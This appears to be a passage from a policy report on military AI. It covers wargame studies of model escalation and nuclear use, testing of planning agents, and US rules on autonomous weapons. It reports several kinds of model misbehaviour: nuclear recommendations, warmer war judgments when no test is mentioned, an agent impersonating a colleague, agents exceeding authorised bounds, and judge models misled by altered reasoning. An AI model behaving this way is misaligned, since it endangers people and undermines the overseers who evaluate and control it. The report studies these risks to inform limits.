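All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario, but GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them often. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

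The average score can mislead because five steps of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear attack, though few people would consider them equally bad. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base scored about the same, but GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions.

### Models against human experts

Rivera's game had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared humans and models in the same crisis. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games by such teams. In the first part of the crisis, an American carrier group near Taiwan faces many small Chinese militia boats. In the second, a new American AI weapon has misfired and caused casualties on the boats.

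GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts than the oldest one. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 fired on the boats more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the carrier group and avoid escalation.

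The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another. Describing them in the prompt as strict pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Real advisers disagree, and their arguments can change a decision, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis.

Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the two studies are now mainly of historical interest. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

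### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London, tested later models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in a tournament of 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender, valued at −95, to strategic nuclear war, valued at 1,000. The players saw descriptions of the options but not their values.

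Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 percent of the games. This figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats against the enemy's homeland, not strikes.

All-out nuclear war happened in three of the tournament's games, but a model chose it in only one. Gemini made that choice in a scenario whose prompt included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose lesser actions, valued at 725 and 950, and a rule that simulates accidents raised both to 1,000, the value for all-out nuclear war. A forum post mocked the press coverage with the headline *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* than by AI decisions, which matches the tournament's count of two accidents and one deliberate choice.

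No player chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules partly explain it. The player who chose the higher option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A big enough lead won the game, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. A player who made concessions to an aggressive opponent would therefore lose ground and get nothing in return.

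The rules are only part of the explanation, though. The players chose to return all forces to their starting positions 45 times. The smallest concession, a symbolic gesture, was valued only slightly lower, at −5, but no player used it in roughly 650 choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It took an action valued at 450 or more in one of six open-ended games but in all eight games with a deadline. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. But the deadline games also had more frightening prompts, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and another about the overthrow of the player's government. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

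*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four models play 80 games under each set of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the ordinary games, 42.5 percent of the games in which players could communicate, and all of the games in which players knew that play would end after exactly ten periods. Claude Sonnet started no wars in the ordinary games or in those with communication, but its games also ended in war when it knew the end point.

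### Under 2 percent or 100 percent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study, found far less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put every version of each to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

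Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. In one version, their side was already winning comfortably, so a nuclear strike would only make the win certain. GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that version, but did so in 90 percent of runs when its side would otherwise lose.

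All three of these 2026 nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers in Jensen and colleagues' study and in every run of Touchent's easy-win scenario. In Payne's tournament, it took an action valued at 450 or more in 64 percent of its games. Part of the difference arises because Jensen's figure counts individual answers while Payne's counts whole games. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Most of the rest presumably comes from the rules and prompts. Touchent's prompt mentioned no downside to launching, whereas Jensen's scenarios left room for judgment and always offered the option not to escalate.

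### Proposed causes

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn to escalate from writing on international relations, which they think focuses more on how conflicts grow than on how they end. Testing this directly would require training one model with that literature and another without it, which none of these researchers did.

Touchent provides indirect evidence that training text affects how often models launch. When an English prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs of the easy win, compared with 37 percent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. This difference is consistent with an effect of training text because Japanese has many words for the victims and relics of the atomic bombings. But Touchent could not inspect the training data, and five of the nine models launched about as often in Japanese as in English.

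The later stages of training probably matter too, since GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons and the finished GPT-4 did not. The comparison is imperfect because the finished model also follows instructions better and received a fuller history of the game. Payne suspects that training on human ratings explains why GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games, but he could not test this from outside OpenAI.

Researchers have tested the effect of prompts much more thoroughly. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera's neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to consider de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are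 premature.

That conclusion goes too far, because they tested one model and did not measure whether its countries still achieved their aims. If fewer than fifty words in a prompt can halve escalation, other wording could presumably increase it, and an officer writing the prompt in a real crisis may be thinking about how to win. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a game about Greenland in which all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects. Sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models, with no significant change in the other five.

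A third proposed cause is that nothing real is at stake. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Researchers can test this only indirectly, by varying what they tell the models. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, and the models still escalated.

Telling models that they are being tested changes their answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be as a national leader to start a full-scale war. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models' ratings without the sentence, while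 civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 models' ratings with it. A model could therefore pass a safety test and then give more warlike advice in a headquarters where nobody mentions testing.

### From the game to the headquarters

In Payne's games, the models acted as leaders and their choices took effect at once, whereas a model advising a real commander has no such power. Touchent and Jensen cast their models as advisers, and those models still recommended nuclear threats or strikes. But none of these researchers gave the advice to an officer and recorded what she did with it, which is the most important experiment still missing. An officer may reject a reckless proposal immediately, or she may choose the second most aggressive of five options because it looks moderate beside the first.

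The menus also leave out options that real decision-makers have. The models in Jensen's study could not consult an ally, ask for more information or send a private message to the enemy. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. They often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve.

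People also escalate in simulated crises. In Lamparth's experiment, expert teams that had acted aggressively in the first part had a 94 percent chance of doing so again in the second, and teams that had tried to calm things down had a 65 percent chance of turning aggressive. For GPT-4 the figures were 99 and 73 percent. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American students in simulations that included crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

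These comparisons undermine the claim that models are generally more warlike than people. They provide little evidence about nuclear weapons, because neither tested nuclear use and Jensen's study had no human participants. A model can also give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it, unlike a single aggressive human adviser.

Reading a model's stated reasons may not help an officer much. The models in Solopova's study explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became more severe. In one of the Greenland games, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while justifying its choices in legal and institutional language.

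Critics can also object that we learn little from an experiment if a few words change its result, which is a good reason to distrust any headline percentage. But the instability is itself a problem for an army, because its officers would not all word a question the same way. Answers can vary even when the wording is identical. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

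Finally, companies replace models faster than researchers can publish, so results for GPT-3.5 are almost no help in predicting how a model that an army might buy now would behave. Sensitivity to wording has persisted across models, however, and Chupilkin found it in models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It is reasonable to expect the next model to be sensitive to wording until tests show otherwise, but not to expect any particular rate of escalation.

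### Limits that the findings support

The studies justify keeping language models away from decisions to start or widen a war. A model should not be able to order an attack on a new country, raise the alert level of nuclear forces or send a threat to a foreign government. These steps can be irreversible, and a model that gives different answers to the same question is not fit to take them, even if models are no worse than people on average.

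Leaders who use a model's advice on these questions should also see answers from more than one run. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, leaders briefed on only one run would not know that the answers differed. Staff should not tell the model in the prompt to win regardless of the consequences, and they should work out at least one concession themselves, since Payne's players never offered any.

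Planners need to be similarly careful when a model plays the enemy. Jensen's models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect real doctrine or a stereotype from the training data. If it is a stereotype, planners who trust the simulation might strike first to prevent an attack the enemy had not planned.

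The findings do not justify banning models from wargames. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher who runs simulations of American nuclear strategy describes the aim as exploration, not prediction. A game can be useful if it reveals a danger planners had overlooked, even if its percentages mean nothing. The findings also do not justify banning software that recognises trucks, checks supply tables or shoots down missiles, because none of these experiments tested those tasks.

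The boundary is harder to draw for planning agents. Suppose an agent with orders to stop rocket fire on a town finds that the enemy has moved its launchers two kilometres into a neighbouring country. The agent may treat them as ordinary additions to its target list, but striking them could bring that country into the war. A rule against widening a war would therefore have to list the changes that require a political decision, such as striking another country, using a new kind of weapon or attacking a new class of target, and the software would have to stop when a plan included one of them.

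## Can agents be tested well enough to field?

A rule that an agent must stop before it widens a war is useful only if the agent follows it, and an army would normally check this by testing. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. But engineers developed most testing methods for weapons and software that behave more predictably than agents do.

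### Why a few hundred trials can be enough

An army that buys 50,000 artillery fuses cannot test them all, because each fuse works only once. If testers fire 300 picked at random and all of them work, the testers can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the batch is faulty. This holds only if the other fuses are like the ones fired, one firing does not affect the next, and gunners later use the fuses in similar conditions, since a test in the desert is weak evidence of how fuses will work in an Arctic winter.

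Testers can run software as often as they like, but it has too many possible inputs to try them all. They therefore sort the inputs into groups that the program should handle the same way, try a few from each group, and concentrate on the boundaries. If a program must reject strikes within 200 metres of a farmhouse, they might try 50, 199, 201 and 1,000 metres. They can skip 640, because the program should handle it the same way as 1,000. When programmers release a new version, testers run the old tests again.

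Autonomous weapons are already hard to test with these methods. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. It recommends doing much of the testing in simulation. Testers can also try the software on a cheap drone, and then on a modified fighter, before installing it in the aircraft it is meant for.

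The guidebook does not cover "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it applies to a loitering munition but not to a planning agent. For planning agents, officials have to rely on broader guidance on AI-enabled systems, such as *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. In the valley example, the claim might be that recognition software will mistake fewer than one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. The evidence might be that it made two mistakes on a thousand photographs of lorries. The argument would be that these photographs resemble what the drones will film. If the testers took every photograph in summer and the army attacks in snow, the evidence remains true but no longer supports the claim.

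Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of the case for agents. In their August 2026 review, they collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what has to be true of a system for each practice to be informative. They identified eight such assumptions and concluded that all of them hold less well for agents.

The review bases this conclusion on reasoning about how agents and tests work and on interviews with a dozen experts, but it did not include tests of any agents. Classified programmes may have solved problems that the public documents leave open. The review is therefore good evidence about the limits of published methods but much weaker evidence about any particular system.

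### What agents change

Three of the eight assumptions are that testers can *specify* in advance what a system may do, which inputs it will receive and which other systems it will connect to. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates forces. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignments" and might test only the first. Finer categories would separate the two, but somebody has to think of them, and an agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody has listed.

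Three more assumptions concern *stability*: repeated trials give consistent results, old results stay valid until somebody changes the system, and the system's objective stays the same. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, because each step depends on the one before and small differences grow. Both plans may be sound, but testing one then provides only weak evidence about the other.

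The Department of Defense has a similar worry about machines that keep learning in service. A vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid everything brown, including a dirt road it needs to use. Tests of such a machine provide "only a snapshot" of its performance. An agent that keeps notes can change in much the same way without retraining.

The seventh assumption is that testers can *infer the behaviour of the whole from its parts*. Suppose one agent plans supplies and another plans strikes. Each plan is sound by itself, but under the supply plan a brigade waits at the river until Thursday, while under the strike plan it has crossed by Wednesday. Testers who examined the agents separately would miss the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model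 had complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

The last assumption is that a person can *supervise* the system. If an agent proposes new tasks whenever units report a change, the number of proposals depends on how fast the agent works, not on how many officers are available to check them. Officers would receive the most proposals during a battle, when they have the least time.

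Richard and colleagues do not assess the evidence on supervision. That would require experiments on people, which were outside their review, and nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring how reliable the agent is. This is a large omission, because human oversight is the safeguard that armed forces mention most often. Experiments on automation bias provide some of the missing evidence, but they tested simpler machines than these agents.

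### From a passed test to a wrong map

In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains the shared map for a group of warships. It decides which ships and aircraft to ask for information and keeps its memory when the watch officer changes. The following details are invented.

Testers start the agent with an empty memory and show it a slow vessel that is not broadcasting its identity. Radar alone cannot identify the vessel, so the agent asks a patrol aircraft to look. The aircraft reports a missile boat, and the agent marks the vessel as hostile. The testers repeat the exercise 300 times with different vessels, the agent is right every time, and the navy approves it.

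Three weeks into a deployment, the agent detects a slow vessel in a fishing ground when no aircraft is free to check it. It infers that the vessel is a fishing boat and stores that as a note. The officers on the next watch see the label "fishing boat" on their map, with nothing to show that it was inferred rather than observed. Later, a missile boat of similar size enters the same waters at the same speed. The agent matches it to the stored note, concludes that the map has no gap there, and sends the aircraft elsewhere. The stored note has led to a different result from the test, even though the radar data are the same.

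The navy's rules call for a new test when the software is changed, and it has not been changed. Erasing the agent's memory every night would restore the test conditions, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful. It would be better to label inferences as inferences, let them expire after a few hours, and test the agent with three weeks of accumulated notes. These measures would prevent this error, although others could arise from the same source.

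### Twenty steps at 99 percent

An agent's work is a chain of steps, so small error rates compound. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). With 100 steps, that falls to 37 percent. To complete 99 percent of its 20-step tasks without error, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps. A tester who checks steps one at a time might therefore approve an agent that makes a mistake in almost one in five of its 20-step tasks.

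The calculation assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, which is doubtful. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models office-style tasks that involved requesting data from online services, singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed about 95 percent of the single tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 35 percent of the longest chains, but it passed 73 percent. Part of the difference arises because the grading did not check every intermediate task. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the end.

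However, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom notice their first mistake or recover from it. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a long run to 44 percent in the last third.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages may not be exact. In a run they describe separately, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

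Suppose an agent averages 99 percent accuracy per step, but its errors come in groups of five. Only about 4 percent of 20-step runs then go wrong, compared with 18 percent if errors were independent, but each bad run contains about five errors. An officer can correct one wrong map reference fairly easily. A plan that is wrong from the second step onwards is harder to repair, though it may also be easier to notice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, calls independence "a useful null model" and describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

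How much an agent's performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An army therefore has to test agents on complete tasks of the kind it wants done, and should not use an error rate from supply paperwork to predict how an agent will plan a campaign.

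### Five narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control." They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature.

The first is that the agent works within a *bounded mission*. The navy might claim only that its agent can track surface vessels in one strait, using four named sensors, for up to a week. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. But an enemy has good reason to create conditions outside the specification, with decoys or jamming, so somebody must also watch for when that happens.

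Testers can also check the whole sequence of actions, not just the final answer. An agent that guesses a vessel's identity correctly without asking for an aircraft has passed by luck. An agent can also do the work correctly and go wrong only in delivering the answer. After excluding chains that no model could pass, Wan and colleagues found that this happened in 77 percent of failed runs on the longest chains. Nearly all these runs came from two of the simulated settings, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere.

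Checking every step by hand is slow, and testers increasingly use another model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They consider such judges better suited to picking out runs for people to examine than to certifying an agent.

*Limits enforced in software* are the most dependable of these measures because they do not rely on the agent's judgment. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect and blocks, for example, any message sent to an artillery battery without an officer's approval code. In July 2026, AI agents went beyond their authorised bounds during company evaluations, which is a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone. But programmers can enforce only what they can define precisely, and "no strike order without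 approval" is much easier to define than "do not leave the main attack exposed".

Testers can support a claim about *variation between runs* by giving an agent the same task many times with the same starting memory. Wan and colleagues had 19 models attempt each task five times. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once ranged only from 85 to 92 percent, but the share that it solved all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. The second figure matters more to a commander, who usually gets one attempt. An agent can score well on that measure and still have a serious weakness, such as misidentifying one type of vessel every time.

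Finally, *approval can expire*. It might lapse after 30 days, when the navy adds a sensor or another agent, or when the agent's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. To detect changes in behaviour, the navy could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and run it on a sample of the live data. On Thursday the deployed agent labels the missile boat a fishing boat, while the copy, which has no stored note, requests an aircraft. The difference would alert somebody if the sample included that vessel.

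A disagreement could also mean that the deployed agent has learned something useful. Nobody has established how large a change should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call a main unresolved problem. They also acknowledge that many of their proposed methods are untried in military command. Approvals that expire also need people to renew them, and the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

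### The cost of waiting

Many in the military would reply that soldiers may also die because of delay, while testers examine a tool that would have found the launcher firing at them. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", though he has not made quite that argument. He also ordered monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are deploying. Critics in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* object that this rewards fast adoption rather than reliability.

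Whether a test is worth the delay depends partly on how long the army will use the tool. In an invented example, a new tool has an 80 percent chance of working and saving four lives a month, and a 20 percent chance of failing and causing ten deaths a month. Fielding it immediately saves a net 1.2 lives a month on average. A three-month test that reliably identifies a bad tool saves no lives while it runs, but raises the average to 3.2 lives a month afterward. Testing first saves more lives if the army needs the tool for more than about five months. In a six-week emergency, the army would do better to field it at once.

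Real tests are less reliable than this, and the army would not know the 80 percent figure. The army could also withdraw a bad tool once the harm became obvious, which favours fielding early. But some harm never becomes obvious, such as a strike on the wrong truck that everybody records as a success.

Staged fielding is a middle course, in which an army gives a system more to do as evidence about it accumulates. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a version called task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as they qualify a human operator. The navy in the example might use these stages:

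| Stage | What the agent does | What the navy learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds a map that no commander uses | How often its map differs from the crew's | How officers will react to its advice |
| 2 | Suggests where to send the patrol aircraft | How often officers accept bad suggestions | How it performs with weeks of stored notes |
| 3 | Maintains the map for one strait, with approval for 30 days | Whether its behaviour changes as its memory grows | How it copes with an enemy trying to deceive it |
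| 4 | Maintains the map in a wider area, within enforced limits | How it performs in more varied conditions | How it will perform in a major war |

Fielding a tool in stages limits the harm while the navy learns whether it works. In the invented case, giving an untested tool to the whole force for three months would cause 30 deaths if the tool were bad. If only a tenth of the force used it, a bad tool would cause about three deaths, and a good one would still save about one life.

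The navy should set the standard for each stage before it sees the results, because officers who have spent a year on a project will be tempted to call a disappointing figure good enough. It also needs a rule for moving the agent back a stage. In a war, commanders will want to skip stages, and skipping them is easier to defend for an agent that suggests where to send an aircraft than for one that labels ships as hostile.

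## Who should set the limits: commanders, lawmakers or suppliers?

Armed forces that set their own limits and test standards can relax them in wartime. Three groups in the United States could impose firmer ones. The Pentagon's leaders issue directives that bind the armed forces, Congress passes laws that bind the Pentagon, and the companies that supply AI models can write conditions into their contracts. In 2026 each group claimed some right to set the limits, and the Pentagon and one supplier, Anthropic, went to court over the issue.

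### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out how the US armed forces may develop and field autonomous weapons. US policy doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

The main rule of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand. Someone must also determine that using the weapon would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

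Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

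The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, and some software falls outside it entirely:

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Exempt |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has locked on to | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Device that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, but uses no physical force and affects only equipment | Exempt |
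| Eight drones hunting for launchers in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Required before development and before fielding |
| Maven or Agent Network | Not a weapon | Outside the directive |

Ships' guns are exempt because there is no slower alternative, not because their safety record is perfect. Senior officials must approve the drones in the valley, but only as a type of weapon. After that, the commander can choose the area and the forty minutes in which they operate without asking Washington.

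The last row shows the largest gap, and the proposed treaty rules have the same gap. The directive also leaves out mines and cyber operations.

### "Appropriate" and "intended"

The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. Judgment also doesn't require manual control, since people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sets seven limits before launch may therefore have done enough.

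There is a good argument for this flexibility, since a rule loose enough for a warship under missile attack would be far too loose for an attack on a bridge. But it means outsiders can hardly ever establish that an army has broken the rule. If an officer has six seconds to approve a strike on a truck that will stay put for half an hour, most people would call that too little judgment. The army can still call that level of judgment appropriate, because the directive does not specify a minimum time or what information the officer must have.

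The second flexible word is "intended". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Suppose an officer sees three launchers in the quarry and fires a missile that will recognise them when it arrives. By then two have left and a mobile crane has parked beside the third. The missile's software has to choose between the launcher and the crane, just as an autonomous weapon would, but it needs no senior review because its designers intended it to hit only what the officer had picked.

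The physicist Mark Gubrud objected to this category in 2015, arguing that it let weapons that identify and attack targets by themselves escape certification. The directive closes one loophole by requiring the review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if crews seldom switch that mode on. But it still classifies the missile by its purpose, whereas the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons chose to classify systems by what they can do.

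Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. He wants the Pentagon to update its definitions but keep the framework. The 2023 version was still in force when he wrote in July 2026. Updating the definitions seems right for missiles, where officials could add a test of what the software does after launch. It would not be enough for planning agents, because no definition of a weapon will cover software that only recommends targets.

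### What the auditors found

A directive also depends on people following it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects in October 2026. Officials told the auditors that projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons technology for defeating camouflage and recognising targets.

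Departing from a guideline does not in itself make a weapon dangerous, since a team might neglect the paperwork and still test its software well. But shortcuts in target recognition are risky, because the commander in the valley relies on it to spare tractors and ambulances and cannot check it herself. The finding is also more credible because it comes from officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

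The auditors can only recommend changes. The Pentagon's own AI oversight office was badly short of staff earlier in the year and was also poorly placed to insist on them. Compliance with the guidelines therefore depends mostly on project managers, who are under pressure to deploy AI quickly.

### What Congress has proposed

Until recently, Congress had mainly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. The 2026 act also ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. None of these provisions limits what a weapon may do.

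The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. It would also require that:

- people can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
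- a fail-safe allows manual control
- the system sends its controllers adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind each target it selects
- the Pentagon records failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

Most of this came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted it, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's draft still largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

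The records of target selection may be the most useful item on the list, because they could help settle disputes like the one over Lavender. They would also let investigators tell a recognition error from an outdated file. But they would have to show what the officer looked at as well as what the software did.

The requirement for supervision is harder to apply. In the valley example, nobody can supervise or stop the drones for the 28 minutes after they lose contact. If the law requires a working link throughout, it rules out the weapons that armies most want when jamming is heavy. The drones would comply if a timer counted as a means of termination, but the two soldiers in the captured launcher would still die. Lawmakers would do better to settle in the law itself whether a timer is enough than to leave the question to the Pentagon's lawyers.

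The committee's draft would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That is stronger than the policy statement Congress adopted for 2025. But the draft leaves out the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

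Enforcement may be the draft's weakest part. Liang notes that the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected, and that the administration proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also create a robotics and autonomous systems command. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that the command's leader would be the main operational test authority for such systems. An officer responsible for preparing drone forces would then help decide whether the drones were good enough, even though a bad result would reflect on his own command.

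A House Armed Services subcommittee drafted sections on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, reporting AI incidents, and deploying AI models rapidly. Requiring the Pentagon to update its own policy lets it decide most of the content. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, writes that the two chambers produced their drafts in a year when Congress and the Pentagon openly disagreed over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. That disagreement may help explain why Republicans were willing to write limits into law for a Republican administration.

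The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, adopts much of the Senate's work on research and testing. For example, it keeps sections from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on an alternative route for testing new weapons and on developing low-cost ones. The House text's research title adds requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships and a plan for army reconnaissance units built around drones. Its procurement title calls for standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

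These sections are mostly about getting autonomous systems built and tested. They do not replace the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, manual control and nuclear launch. Those rules are binding only if they are in the act that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

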